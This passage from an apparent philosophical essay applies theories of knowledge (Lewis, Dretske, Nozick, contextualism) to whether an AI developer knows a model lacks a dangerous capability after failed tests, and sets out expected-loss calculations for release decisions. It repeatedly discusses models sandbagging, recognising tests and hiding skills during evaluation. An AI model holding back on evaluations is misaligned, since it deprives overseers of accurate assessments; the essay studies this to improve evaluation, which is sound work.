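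Claim 4 is in a worse position because it resembles the belief that no car in the city will be stolen tonight. If the 10,000 combinations are independent, the chance that none of them brings out a missed capability is only about 37%. In this example, the doubt not only keeps the developer from knowing claim 4 but also makes the claim more likely false than true. If the rate were one in a million, the chance would be about 99%, and whether the developer knows claim 4 would again be like the question about the car.

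Vogel doubts that the parked car refutes closure. Psychologists have found that people tend either to ignore a small chance or to give it too much weight, and that mentioning the chance can move them from ignoring it to overweighting it. The owner may claim to know where the car is while ignoring the chance of theft, then withdraw the claim once someone mentions it. We would then never say, at any one moment, that the owner knows where the car is but not whether it is still there.

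If lottery-like doubts removed knowledge, we would know very little about anything out of sight. Someone who directs a friend to a luncheonette a few blocks away does not know that no fire has just broken out there. Vogel calls this result "semi-skepticism" and leaves open what people know in such cases.

An ordinary doubt rests on evidence about the particular case. The car's owner has such a doubt after hearing that a thief was at work on Avenue A that afternoon. A developer has one if its testers saw the model identify a task as a test, or if the model's scores dropped whenever a task looked like a test.

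The possibility that a model held back during evaluation can raise different kinds of doubt at different times. If researchers found that 1 in 50 models of some type held back, but could not tell which ones, every developer of such a model would have a lottery-like doubt. If one developer then found signs of holding back in its own logs, its doubt would become an ordinary one.

### Unger's scepticism

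Invariantism is the view that the standard for a true claim to "know" does not vary with the context of the person making the claim. Invariantists disagree about how high this standard is. In his 1975 book *Ignorance*, Peter Unger set it as high as possible, arguing that knowing something requires absolute certainty. He argued that "certain" is an absolute term like "flat". A road with any bumps is not strictly flat, and a person is not strictly certain of something if it is possible to be more certain of anything else. Unger also thought such certainty would be dogmatic, because it would mean treating all future evidence as irrelevant.

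On this view the developer does not know claim 4, but it does not know claim 1 either, because the logs could be wrong. By the same standard, OpenAI did not know in September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Unger's standard therefore gives a regulator no reason to trust one developer less than another. A regulator that required knowledge in this sense before release could not approve any product.

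Unger's view also has to explain why people constantly say they know things. Jacobson (2010), in *Contextualism, Skepticism, and Invariantism*, compares "know" with "water". We call a liquid water when filling a watering can, and may refuse to call the same liquid water in a pharmaceutical laboratory, but what water is does not change. Similarly, people might claim knowledge more freely on some occasions than on others, although the standard for knowing stays the same. Everyday claims to know could be useful and reasonable even if they are false.

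DeRose objects that this sort of explanation can rescue any definition. Someone could insist that "bachelor" means "male", and explain that calling a married man a bachelor is true but inappropriate. Jacobson replies that DeRose's own theory needs equally detailed assumptions about how people speak, and that DeRose does not supply them. This seems a fair reply to the charge that invariantists explain too little, but it gives no positive reason to think the standard is as high as Unger says.

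### Knowing on fallible evidence

Moderate invariantists think that there is one standard for knowing and that fallible evidence can meet it. They usually reject the sceptic's first premise. Leite compares the sceptical argument with reasoning that if we were living in the twenty-first century, the year would be after 1999, that it is not after 1999, and that we are therefore not living in the twenty-first century. This reasoning is valid, but nobody should accept the conclusion, because the second premise is plainly false. Leite thinks that people can likewise reject the claim that they don't know whether an evil demon is deceiving them, since there are no evil demons and nothing supports the idea that there are.

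A sceptic will answer that a deceived person would say the same. Leite replies with the example of a drunk who slurs his words but is sure that he does not. When he is sober, he has evidence that he is speaking clearly, even though he would wrongly believe he had that evidence if he were drunk. How things would seem to someone who was deceived does not determine what evidence they have when they are not deceived.

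Claim 4 can meet a moderate standard. Suppose a small program identifies plants from photographs and can output only the name of a species. Its developer knows, without running any hacking tests, that it will not break into a bank's network in any planned deployment. A sceptic could invent a hypothesis on which it would, but there is no reason to believe that hypothesis, and the program's design is a good reason to reject it.

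What a developer needs is less clear when the design does not settle the matter. In Dretske's best-known example, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebras", but the animal might be a mule that the zoo has painted. Stine (1976) holds that we know such an animal is a zebra although we have no particular evidence against the painted mule. Vogel thinks the visitor does have evidence, from knowing that zoos generally show genuine animals and that painting a mule would be a lot of trouble. A driver who stops beside a ranch and sees a similar animal has no such background knowledge, and Vogel doubts that the driver knows it is a zebra.

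A developer of a new kind of model is more like the driver. Engineers know what plant identifiers can do, just as visitors know what zoos do, but nobody has a long record of how often the most capable models hide an ability. If Vogel is right, the developer may not know claim 4 even when nobody has any evidence that the model is holding back, because the developer first needs background evidence that models trained in this way seldom do. On Stine's view, the developer can know claim 4 more easily, but only if circumstances are normal, which nobody has yet established for these models.

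The developer also can't get that background evidence by reasoning from its own results. It might copy Moore and argue that the model failed 300 times, so it will fail in deployment, so it is not holding back. Leite discusses a similar inference from a person's appearance to the conclusion that the person is not in disguise. Someone with no opinion yet about the disguise should not take the appearance at face value, because they can see that a disguise would make it misleading. Similarly, the developer's step from 300 failures to failure in deployment already assumes that the model was trying.

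### Denying closure

Dretske and Robert Nozick reject the sceptic's second premise. In their view, a person can know something without being in a position to know everything that they know follows from it, so the developer might know claim 4 without knowing that the holding-back hypothesis is false.

Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, compares knowing with regretting. Tom regrets drinking three martinis and knows this implies that he drank something, but he does not regret drinking something. Dretske's main argument is that a reason to believe something need not be a reason to believe what it implies. A boy who looks into a jar and sees cookies has a good reason to believe that there are cookies in it. If there are cookies, a physical world exists outside the boy's mind, but what he sees is no reason to believe that, because hallucinated cookies would look the same. Dretske calls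 such remote consequences "heavyweight implications".

The same can happen with test results. Suppose that before the tests a developer thinks it 70% likely that the model lacks the capability, 25% likely that it has the capability and would show it in the tests, and 5% likely that it is holding back and will show the capability in deployment. The model then fails every test, which rules out the second possibility. The probability of claim 4 rises from 70% to about 93%, but the probability that the model is holding back also rises, from 5% to about 7%. The failures therefore support claim 4 but count slightly against one of its consequences, that the model is not holding back.

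This shows that a reason for one belief need not be a reason for what follows from it. As Dretske acknowledges, it does not show that closure fails. The developer may need some other reason to reject the holding-back hypothesis before it can know claim 4. Dretske adds that knowing something requires ruling out only some possibilities of error, which he calls the relevant alternatives. If a painted mule is not a relevant alternative, the visitor can know that the animal is a zebra without being able to rule out the mule.

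The result sounds odd when the developer states it: "We know that the model will not show this capability in deployment, but we do not know that it isn't holding back in order to show it there." DeRose calls sentences of this form abominable. Dretske agrees that they are ridiculous to say but thinks they can be true, just as an empty refrigerator can be full of gas molecules. "Empty" normally means empty of food, and knowing something normally doesn't require ruling out remote possibilities.

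In the same volume, John Hawthorne objects to Dretske that without closure we would also lose the principle that someone who knows two things together can know each of them. Claim 4 implies that the holding-back hypothesis is false, so it is equivalent to the longer claim that claim 4 is true *and* the hypothesis is false. Someone who knows claim 4 therefore seems to know the longer claim, and so to know that the hypothesis is false. Dretske accepted in 1970 that a person who knows two things together knows each of them, so to keep his view he must say that a person can know claim 4 without knowing an obvious restatement of it. That is hard to accept, and most philosophers prefer to keep closure.

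Even if Dretske is right, his view would be of little use in a safety case. A regulator who learns that the developer cannot rule out the holding-back hypothesis will want to know how probable that hypothesis is, whether or not the developer still counts as knowing claim 4.

### Sensitivity and safety

Nozick rejected closure because he thought that knowledge requires sensitivity, a condition he set out in his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not hold it if it were false. Your belief that you have hands is sensitive, because you would notice if you had lost them. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat is insensitive, because you would still hold it if you were one. Nozick concluded that you know you have hands but do not know that you are not a brain in a vat.

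Whether the developer's belief in claim 4 is sensitive depends on the most likely way for the claim to be false. Suppose that the model would have the skill, use it openly and succeed in the sandbox as well as in deployment. The testers would have noticed, so the belief is sensitive, and on Nozick's view the developer may know claim 4. Now suppose instead that a customer would connect a scanner that the sandbox lacked. The tests would have come out the same and the developer would still believe claim 4, so on Nozick's view the developer does not know it, even if we set sceptical arguments aside.

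Sensitivity resembles the detection premise, that tests would probably have shown a capability if the model had it. But the detection premise comes in degrees, whereas a belief is either sensitive or not. Sensitivity also seems too strict. In an example that Leite adapts from Timothy Williamson, someone looks at a twenty-foot pole and believes that it is more than ten feet tall. The pole comes in two sections, and if it were not more than ten feet tall, it would be nine and a half. The observer judges heights badly and would still believe it was more than ten feet. The belief is therefore insensitive, but the observer seems to know, because the pole is so tall that a mistake is unlikely.

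Philosophers who share that reaction often replace sensitivity with safety, an idea associated with Ernest Sosa. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. (This is a different use of the word from the safety of an AI system.) The two tests give different results for the three kinds of doubt:

| Belief | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| No all-powerful deceiver wrote the logs | No | Yes, if nothing like such a deceiver exists |
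| One particular untested customer, out of 10,000, will not bring out the capability | No | Probably not, if any customer could as easily be the exception |
| The model is not holding back, although testers saw it recognise tests | No | Doubtful |

All three beliefs are insensitive, which helps explain why each can seem impossible to know. The safety condition separates the radical doubt from the other two. But a belief's safety depends on facts that the developer may be wrong about. A belief that the model is not holding back is unsafe if the model's training could easily have taught it to hold back, even if the developer has never considered the possibility.

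Belief in claim 4 itself is often unsafe for more ordinary reasons. Adding one sentence to a prompt sharply raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on Meta's buffer overflow tests. If a customer could easily find such a sentence, a belief in claim 4 based on the lower score could easily have been false. No small change in prompts or users would make claim 4 false for the plant identifier, so the belief is safe there.

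### Doubts with evidence behind them

Leite's reply to the evil demon hypothesis depends on there being no reason to believe it. He says that if we had good reason to believe a hypothesis, we would have to set aside any evidence that we would lack if it were true. A developer whose logs contain signs that a model was holding back therefore cannot answer that its models don't do that, because that is now in question. It may still cite the tests the model failed, but it would have seen the same failures whether the model was holding back or lacked the ability.

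Other philosophers who reject scepticism reach the same verdict for different reasons. Vogel says that a visitor who felt there was a chance of a switch would have reason to doubt that the animal is a zebra, and so would not know that it is one. Denying closure does not help the developer either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske counts an alternative as relevant if it is objectively possible. Signs of holding back are evidence of such a possibility. If there is one, the developer has to exclude it to know claim 4, and would have had to even if nobody had looked at the logs.

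Unger's is the only view on which the evidence makes no difference. He would have denied that the developer knew claim 4 even before anyone saw a suspicious log, and he would say the same about the plant identifier. A developer that dismisses a critic's evidence-backed doubt by saying that nobody can rule out everything is answering Unger when it should be answering the critic.

Critics can also confuse a mere possibility with a doubt backed by evidence. The objection "You can't prove that it isn't sandbagging" raises only a possibility if the critic has no evidence about this model or others like it. Leite gives the example of a happily married man who opens a fortune cookie and reads that his wife does not love him. He can dismiss the message because a cookie is no evidence about his marriage. A log in which the model reasons about being tested is some evidence of sandbagging, although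 a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

Suppose a developer first thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is holding back, and that signs of test recognition are four times as likely if it is as if it is not. After seeing such signs, the developer should raise that estimate to about 4%. Leite does not say how much support turns a bare possibility into a good reason. But many people hesitate to say they know a lottery ticket will lose when its chance of winning is one in a million, so it would be hard to defend a claim to know that the model is not holding back when there is a 4% chance that it is.

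The developer can still try to lower that figure. It can check whether the model fails equally often in runs where it mentions being tested and in runs where it does not. This is weak evidence, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Further training that rewards success on the dangerous task is a better check, because a model that was holding back would have to resist the training as well as the test. If the model still fails, the developer has a reason to believe it lacks the skill, without having to assume that it was trying all along.

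## Replies on which the standard for knowing varies

Contextualists think that what counts as knowing depends on who is speaking. Unger, Nozick and the moderate invariantists all deny this, though they disagree about what knowing requires. On the contextualist view, a product manager can truly say "The developer knows that the model is safe to deploy", and a safety reviewer can truly deny it an hour later, although both are talking about the same developer and the same 300 failed attacks. "Safe to deploy" here means claim 4, that the model would fail in every context of the planned deployment.

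DeRose, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the standard a person must meet for the statement to be true varies. The manager says that the developer's evidence meets an ordinary standard, and the reviewer says that it does not meet a strict one. Both can be right, just as one person can truly say "I am hungry" while another truly says "I am not hungry". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this is a theory about the word "know". The developer and its evidence are the same in both conversations.

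Contextualists use this to answer the sceptical argument. A critic who mentions that the model might be holding back raises the standard, and the developer does not know claim 4 by the higher standard. The manager's earlier statement may still have been true by the standard in force at the time. But a false claim cannot be known by any standard, so if some customer is going to bring out the capability, the manager's statement is false whichever standard applies.

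### What raises the standard

Stewart Cohen's best-known example takes place at Los Angeles airport. Mary and John have to meet an important business contact in Chicago and want to know whether a certain flight stops there. They overhear a passenger, Smith, say after checking his itinerary that he knows it does. Mary points out that the itinerary could contain a misprint or the airline could have changed the schedule. She and John agree that Smith doesn't really know, and they decide to ask the airline.

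If Smith's claim was false, almost nobody knows anything from a printed timetable. If Mary and John were wrong, they should have said, "Smith knows that the flight stops in Chicago, but we need to check further," a statement Cohen finds hard to make sense of. Contextualists avoid both results by saying that Smith spoke truly by his standard and that Mary and John spoke truly by theirs.

Contextualists give different accounts of how the standard rises. For Cohen, a person knows something only if their reasons are good enough to rule out the possibilities of error that are salient in the conversation. DeRose thinks that discussing whether someone knows something tends to raise the standard until only a belief that is sensitive in Nozick's sense meets it, meaning one the person would not hold if it were false. On DeRose's account, a reviewer who says "You don't know that the model isn't holding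 back" helps make the statement true by raising the standard. The developer's belief doesn't meet the raised standard, because the developer would think the model was trying even if it were not.

### Lewis's rules

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, gave the most detailed account. He held that a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring". "We" are the people having the conversation. Evidence eliminates a possibility if the person's experiences and memories would have been different if that possibility had been real.

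The logs of 300 failures eliminate the possibility that the model openly succeeded in the sandbox, but not the possibility that it held back or that it would succeed with a customer's scanner. The developer would have read the same logs in either of those cases. Whether the developer knows claim 4 therefore depends on whether the speakers may ignore these possibilities. Lewis gives several rules for deciding this.

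Under Lewis's Rules of Method, people may presume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation of their evidence is the true one. This presumption could give a developer a reason to think that the sandbox resembles deployment, but Lewis says that it is "very defeasibly" available, so further information can cancel it. A developer that ran no attempts with a scanner already has such information. Similarly, a pollster who questioned only Danes may presume that they represent Danes, but not that they represent Swedes. The presumption also adds nothing to the evidence, and Lewis concedes that nobody can claim to know something from presuppositions alone.

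A further rule, Actuality, overrides the permission. Under this rule, nobody may properly ignore what is the case, even if they cannot tell that it is. OpenAI ran its ExploitGym tests on the premise that its agents were isolated. Many of them were not, so nobody at the company knew that the agents were isolated, however reasonable the premise had once seemed.

Under the Rule of Resemblance, if people may not ignore one possibility, they may not ignore others that saliently resemble it. Lewis uses this rule to explain why nobody knows that their lottery ticket will lose. One ticket is going to win, so nobody may ignore the possibility that it wins, and every other ticket is just like it. The developer's 10,000 untested combinations of users and tools may be in the same position. If one of them will bring out the capability and the others closely resemble it, the developer does not know claim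 3 about any of them, including the harmless ones. But unlike a lottery, which must have a winner, the untested combinations may include none that will bring out the capability. Then there is no real failure for the others to resemble, and this rule does not prevent the developer from knowing claim 3. The developer can't tell from its logs which case it is in.

Lewis has to limit the rule because it would otherwise lead directly to scepticism. Any possibility that a person's evidence fails to eliminate resembles the real situation in that the person has the same evidence in both. Lewis excludes this kind of resemblance but admits that he doesn't know how to justify the exception in a principled way. Critics therefore can't appeal to the rule merely because a model that was holding back would produce identical logs. They would need some other similarity, such as the model having had the same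 training as one that did hold back.

Under the Rule of Belief, people may not ignore a possibility that the person whose knowledge is in question believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. How high is enough may depend on the stakes, with fewer possibilities safe to ignore when a mistake would be disastrous. A 4% chance that a model is hiding a skill may be small enough to ignore if the skill is chess, but far too large if the skill is breaking into hospital networks. Some possibilities can be ignored even when the stakes are high. Lewis's jurors may ignore the idea that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless they learn that the victim's worst enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. Because the rule also covers what a person ought to believe, a developer whose logs show a model recognising tests may not ignore the possibility that it is holding back, even if the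 developer refuses to take that possibility seriously.

### Candid reports

The Rule of Attention causes the most trouble for evaluation reports. Under this rule, a possibility that people are attending to is not properly ignored, however far-fetched it is. Suppose a report lists contexts that were not tested, such as agents that cooperate, agents that run for weeks, or models with commercial scanners. While readers have these contexts in mind, none of them can truly say that the developer knows claim 4. If the report had left out the list, and the contexts were in fact harmless, a reader might have said so truly. Lewis accepts this sort of result. He writes that someone who keeps thinking up remote possibilities would have known more "had he been less imaginative."

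Evaluators who list the conditions they did not test usually still know what they report, because they usually claim less than claim 4. Suppose they report that the model failed 300 times in one sandbox and that they did not test cooperating agents. They still know claim 1, because the model failed those 300 times whatever cooperating agents would have done. Their estimate under claim 2 applied only to similar conditions. The list removes only their knowledge of claim 4, so it is a problem only for evaluators who publish it and then say they know the model is safe everywhere.

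Leaving out the list would do little to protect the developer's knowledge of claim 4. The developer still could not properly ignore a context that is dangerous, or one that its own evidence makes fairly likely to be dangerous. Leaving it out preserves that knowledge only if the untested contexts are harmless and the developer has little reason to suspect them, and then only until someone asks about them.

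Lewis also distinguishes better from worse knowledge. Someone who looks around a study and does not see Possum the cat may know that Possum is not in the study, even while ignoring the closed desk drawers. Someone who also opens the drawers knows it better, because a friend can't undermine that knowledge by mentioning them. If a developer tests the contexts it has listed as untested and still doesn't find the capability, it likewise knows better that the model lacks it.

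Michael Blome-Tillmann has proposed a milder rule than Attention, which forbids people from ignoring a possibility that is compatible with what they are taking for granted in the conversation. Merely mentioning a possibility need not matter, because the speakers may go on taking for granted that it is false. Readers of a report could hear that a deceiver might have forged every log and still assume that this didn't happen. The possibility of cooperating agents would still count, because the report lists it so that readers will stop assuming that cooperation makes no difference. This seems the better rule for evaluation reports because it would stop critics from destroying a developer's knowledge with invented possibilities, without letting developers hide a real gap among them.

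Both versions also prevent a developer from dismissing a report of a new incident by arguing that it knows claim 4, so any evidence against the claim must be misleading. Lewis replies that the new evidence draws attention to a possibility of error, so the developer no longer has the knowledge that would have justified disregarding it.

### Chen's car buyer and safety engineer

In the NASA memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, Chen (2025) applies the theory to engineering. In Chen's example, John reads expert reviews, studies crash-test results and test-drives several cars before he buys a clunky but reliable one. He says he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says he doesn't know. She adds that she doesn't know either, because she designed only one feature and does not fully understand how it fits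 with the rest.

Chen thinks John and Jeanine are both right. On this account, a standard for knowing is a set of relevant alternatives in Dretske's sense. John has ruled out the ones that matter to ordinary buyers, such as poor crash-test results. Jeanine's job is to think about less likely failures, so her set is wider.

Regulation can help the two sides agree on a set of failures, because a regulator and a manufacturer settle which ones the manufacturer must exclude and how confident everyone must be that it has done so. Buyers benefit too, because knowing that a car meets federal safety rules lets them exclude many failures without understanding brakes. Chen warns that buyers may become overconfident if the rules cover less than they think.

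She also warns that aircraft engineers who install three computers as backups for one another gain little if all three share an operating system, because one bug can disable them all. Using different software in each reduces that danger, but it also changes the whole system and introduces new possible failures from the way the parts interact. Similarly, a developer that fixes a model's weakness by adding a filter or a monitoring program has to reconsider the relevant alternatives for the combined system, which earlier negative results may not cover.

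Chen wrote the memorandum as an intern, in a NASA series for preliminary or specialised findings, and it contains no experiment or survey. Cars and aircraft have long accident records, and American rules require aircraft to work safely in "expected and foreseeable conditions", which regulators can describe in some detail. But with advanced AI models, much of the problem is conditions that nobody foresaw. An agreed standard can also be poor, particularly if developers write it themselves.

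People who argue about safety may disagree about more than the standard for knowing. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) treats the conclusion of a safety case as a fallible claim to knowledge. It separates the value judgement, made beforehand, about how much risk is "safe enough" from the factual question of whether the system meets that threshold. The manager and the reviewer might agree on both and still differ over how strong the evidence must be before anyone says "know". Contextualism applies only to this last difference. If the manager thinks one serious break-in a year is acceptable and the reviewer does not, agreeing on what "know" requires will not settle their dispute.

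### Stakes for the person who knows

Subject-sensitive invariantists agree with contextualists that the required strength of evidence can change, but they think it depends on the situation of the person whose knowledge is in question, not on the situation of whoever is describing that person. Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath emphasise what is at stake for that person. John Hawthorne also takes into account the possibilities of error that the person is considering.

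Stanley's version of an example by DeRose illustrates these replies. Hannah and her wife Sarah plan to make a deposit on a Friday afternoon, but see long queues as they drive past their bank. Hannah visited the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago and it was open. In the first case, the deposit isn't urgent, and Hannah says that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the second, a bill is due and their account is nearly empty. Sarah points out that banks change their hours, and Hannah says that she doesn't know after all, although her memory of the visit is the same in both cases.

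Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hannah's memory makes it 95% likely that the bank will be open, and that queuing now would be as bad for her as losing $10. If a missed deposit would cost $20, waiting would cost her $1 on average, so she can reasonably treat the question as settled. If it would cost $2,000, waiting would cost her $100 on average, and she cannot. Langford, in *From SSI to contextualism*, explains that subject-sensitive invariantism follows if knowing something goes together with being able to treat it as a reason for action. If it does, Hannah knows that the bank will be open in the first case but not in the second.

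A bookshop and a hospital might read the same evaluation report before connecting a model to their computers. The bookshop could know that the model will not break into its systems while the hospital does not know the same about its own. A contextualist comparing the two in one conversation would hold both to the same standard.

McGrath (2015), in *Two Purposes of Knowledge-Attribution and the Contextualism Debate*, presents evidence that knowing and acting are connected in this way. People defend decisions by saying "It's OK, I know it's open Saturday", even when a lot depends on being right. They rarely say that someone knows the bank will be open but needs more evidence before relying on it. According to moderate invariantism, the usual view that the standard for knowing is fixed and moderate, such a statement should often be plainly true when the stakes are high. So should a developer's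 statement that "we know the model is safe to release, but we need more evidence before we release it." McGrath claims only that such statements are not clearly true, which is a problem for moderate invariantism but does not refute it.

The connection between knowledge and action has odd results when the stakes change. Baron Reed imagines an investor whose very reliable broker says that a stock will rise. He invests a quarter of his savings, then another quarter, and knows each time that the stock will rise. When the broker proposes investing everything, the risk is too great for him to still know this, so he sells all his stock. The broker then starts again, collecting a fee on each transaction. Fantl and McGrath reply that either the investor never knew, or it would have been reasonable for him to invest everything. Langford objects that this abandons the central idea of their theory, that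 the same evidence can be enough for knowledge at low stakes but not at high stakes.

A developer that releases a model to a quarter of its customers at a time could get into the same cycle, withdrawing the model from everyone whenever it considered a full release. It would be more sensible to say that the evidence is good enough for a limited release but too weak for a general one. DeRose makes a similar suggestion about Jane, who is walking across campus to collect free life insurance when she tells a friend on the phone that she will be back at her university next year. DeRose says that Jane knows she will survive the year well enough to tell her friend this, but not with enough certainty to make the insurance pointless. Langford argues that subject-sensitive invariantists come closer to contextualism the more they allow answers like this.

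The theory faces a further difficulty when one person makes the decision and others bear the harm. If only the developer's own stakes count, a company that would escape liability could know that its model is safe more easily than a company that would have to pay. To be useful for release decisions, the theory has to count harm to outsiders among the stakes. Its defenders still disagree about what "stakes" should mean.

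Chen objects that subject-sensitive invariantism would let John know the car is safe while Jeanine, the expert, does not, because Jeanine considers more ways it could fail. The objection works against Hawthorne's version, in which knowing depends on the possibilities a person considers. It is less effective against Stanley's, in which knowing depends on what is at stake for the person, because John is going to drive the car and has at least as much at stake as Jeanine.

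### Objections to contextualism

If contextualists are right, most people who use the word "know" have not noticed how it works. Two people may argue about whether Kansas is flat, then agree that both were right once one explains that she meant free of mountains and the other that he meant free of any hills. The manager and the reviewer would probably go on arguing even after being told that they are using different standards for "know". Critics conclude that "know" does not work like "flat".

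Cohen replies that people find it harder to notice a shifting standard for some words than for others. DeRose adds that people disagree about whether everyday claims to know conflict with the sceptic's conclusion, so any theory must accept that many speakers are mistaken about the word "know". These are fair replies to the charge that speakers could not fail to notice the shifts. But contextualists also cite how people talk, as in the airport case, as evidence for their theory, so they need speakers to follow the shifts well enough to adjust what they say, yet fail to recognise a shift when someone explains it to them.

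The theory also seems to imply that some apparent disagreements aren't real. McKenna (2015), in a survey also called *Contextualism in Epistemology*, describes Cormac, who tells a friend at the zoo that he knows an animal is a zebra. Someone who hears about it later says, "Cormac's wrong, he doesn't know that," because it might have been a painted mule. This sounds natural, but according to the theory, Cormac was not wrong if he met the standard of his own conversation. Chen answers that such people may be disagreeing about which standard is better. That fits a review meeting, where the reviewer wants the manager to adopt the stricter one, but not a reviewer who reads last week's minutes and simply says that the manager was wrong. Relativists such as John MacFarlane conclude instead from these cases that whether a claim to know is true depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it.

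Even if contextualists can explain the disagreement, shifting standards can make public statements misleading. McGrath notes that people also use "know" to recommend a source, so "Sally knows whether the bank is open" suggests that the listener can take her word for it. A hospital that hears a company say "We know the model is safe" may stop checking, even though the company was using a standard adequate for bookshops. On the contextualist view, the company's statement could be true and still mislead the hospital. To avoid this, the company has to say which possibilities it ruled out and which it set aside.

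The objection from assertion begins with the widely held idea that people should assert only what they know. DeRose uses this idea to support contextualism, because how much evidence people need before asserting something seems to vary with the situation. Hawthorne uses the same idea against contextualism. Suppose the manager and the reviewer have the same evidence, and each should assert only what they could truly claim to know by the standard of their own conversation. The reviewer could then truly say, "The manager doesn't know that the model is safe, but she is in a strong enough position to assert it." Contextualists reply that this sentence sounds odd only because people do not notice that the standard shifts. Other philosophers reject the link between assertion and knowledge. If they are right, both DeRose's argument and Hawthorne's objection fail.

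Experiments give weak evidence that practical stakes affect ordinary people's judgements about who knows, and mixed evidence that mentioning a possible error does. According to McKenna, some studies found an effect of stakes and others an effect of mentioning errors. But further studies found no effect of stakes, and one found no effect of mentioning errors. Langford cites later work from 2017 and 2019 that also challenges the effect of stakes.

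Even a reliable effect would not show that the judgements are true. People tend to overrate small chances, as Vogel noted, and this could lead them to deny knowledge mistakenly. Another explanation, from Jennifer Nagel, is that people expect someone with a lot at stake to look for more evidence before reaching a firm belief, and so think anyone who has not done so is hasty. The tendency to overrate small chances is also a reason for a safety report to attach a probability, or at least a rough range, to each untested context, since readers who see a vivid list of dangers may otherwise overrate them all.

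### Deciding without settling who knows

Suppose that claim 4 is true, that the evaluation was good but not conclusive, and that the remaining chance of a missed capability was 4%. The theories then judge the two speakers as follows:

| Theory | Manager: "The developer knows claim 4" | Reviewer: "The developer does not know claim 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Unger's invariantism | False | True |
| Moderate invariantism, if 4% is low enough | True | False |
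| Contextualism | Can be true | Can be true |
| Subject-sensitive invariantism | True if the developer has little at stake | True if the developer has a lot at stake |

The 4% is the same in every row, and so is the evaluation's likelihood ratio, which does not depend on a theory of "know". Ram Neta's version of contextualism is a partial exception to the rule that the evidence stays the same, because he holds that raising a sceptical hypothesis can stop some of a person's experiences from counting as evidence. But the logs would still contain the same 300 failures, and a developer could still calculate the ratio.

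Lewis himself thought that "know" matters little in science, where the main task is to eliminate possibilities and revise beliefs. He called claims to know a "handy but humble approximation" to a fuller account of what the evidence excludes. He added that jurors care most about how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and whether to convict, and less about whether anyone can truly say that they know.

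A developer can decide in the same way, by comparing expected losses, which are the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that after a general release, the capability would cause $1 billion of harm if it appeared. Releasing only to verified customers would cut that harm to $100 million but give up $10 million of benefits. Withholding the model would give up $50 million of benefits. At a 4% chance that the capability will appear, the expected losses are:

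| Option | Calculation (millions of dollars) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 0.04 × 1,000 | $40 million |
| Verified customers only | 10 + 0.04 × 100 | $14 million |
| Withhold the model | 50 | $50 million |

The developer should release the model to verified customers only, though it could pay for another test first. Suppose the test detects the capability 75% of the time when it is present and never reports it falsely. The test then has a 3% chance of finding the capability, in which case the developer should withhold the model and lose $50 million. Otherwise the chance of danger falls to about 1%, and a general release becomes slightly better than a restricted one. The expected loss with the test is 0.03 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $11.5 million, plus the price of the test. The test is therefore worth buying if it costs less than $2.5 million.

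The manager may think the chance of danger is only 0.5%, while the reviewer thinks it is 4%. In this example, general release is the better choice below about 1.1% and verified access is better above it, so they can investigate whether the chance is above or below that figure. If they can't agree, they can compare the cost of each mistake. Restricting the model when the manager is right costs $5.5 million more than the best choice, and releasing it generally when the reviewer is right costs $26 million more. They should restrict it unless they are much more confident in the manager's figure.

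These calculations are only as good as their estimates. Nobody has a reliable frequency for contexts that no one has thought of, so any figure for them is a judgement that others may reasonably dispute. Some people would refuse to weigh severe and irreversible harm against revenue, and would instead set a limit on the probability of danger. They would still need to estimate that probability, but they could act on the estimate without deciding whether the developer knows claim 4.
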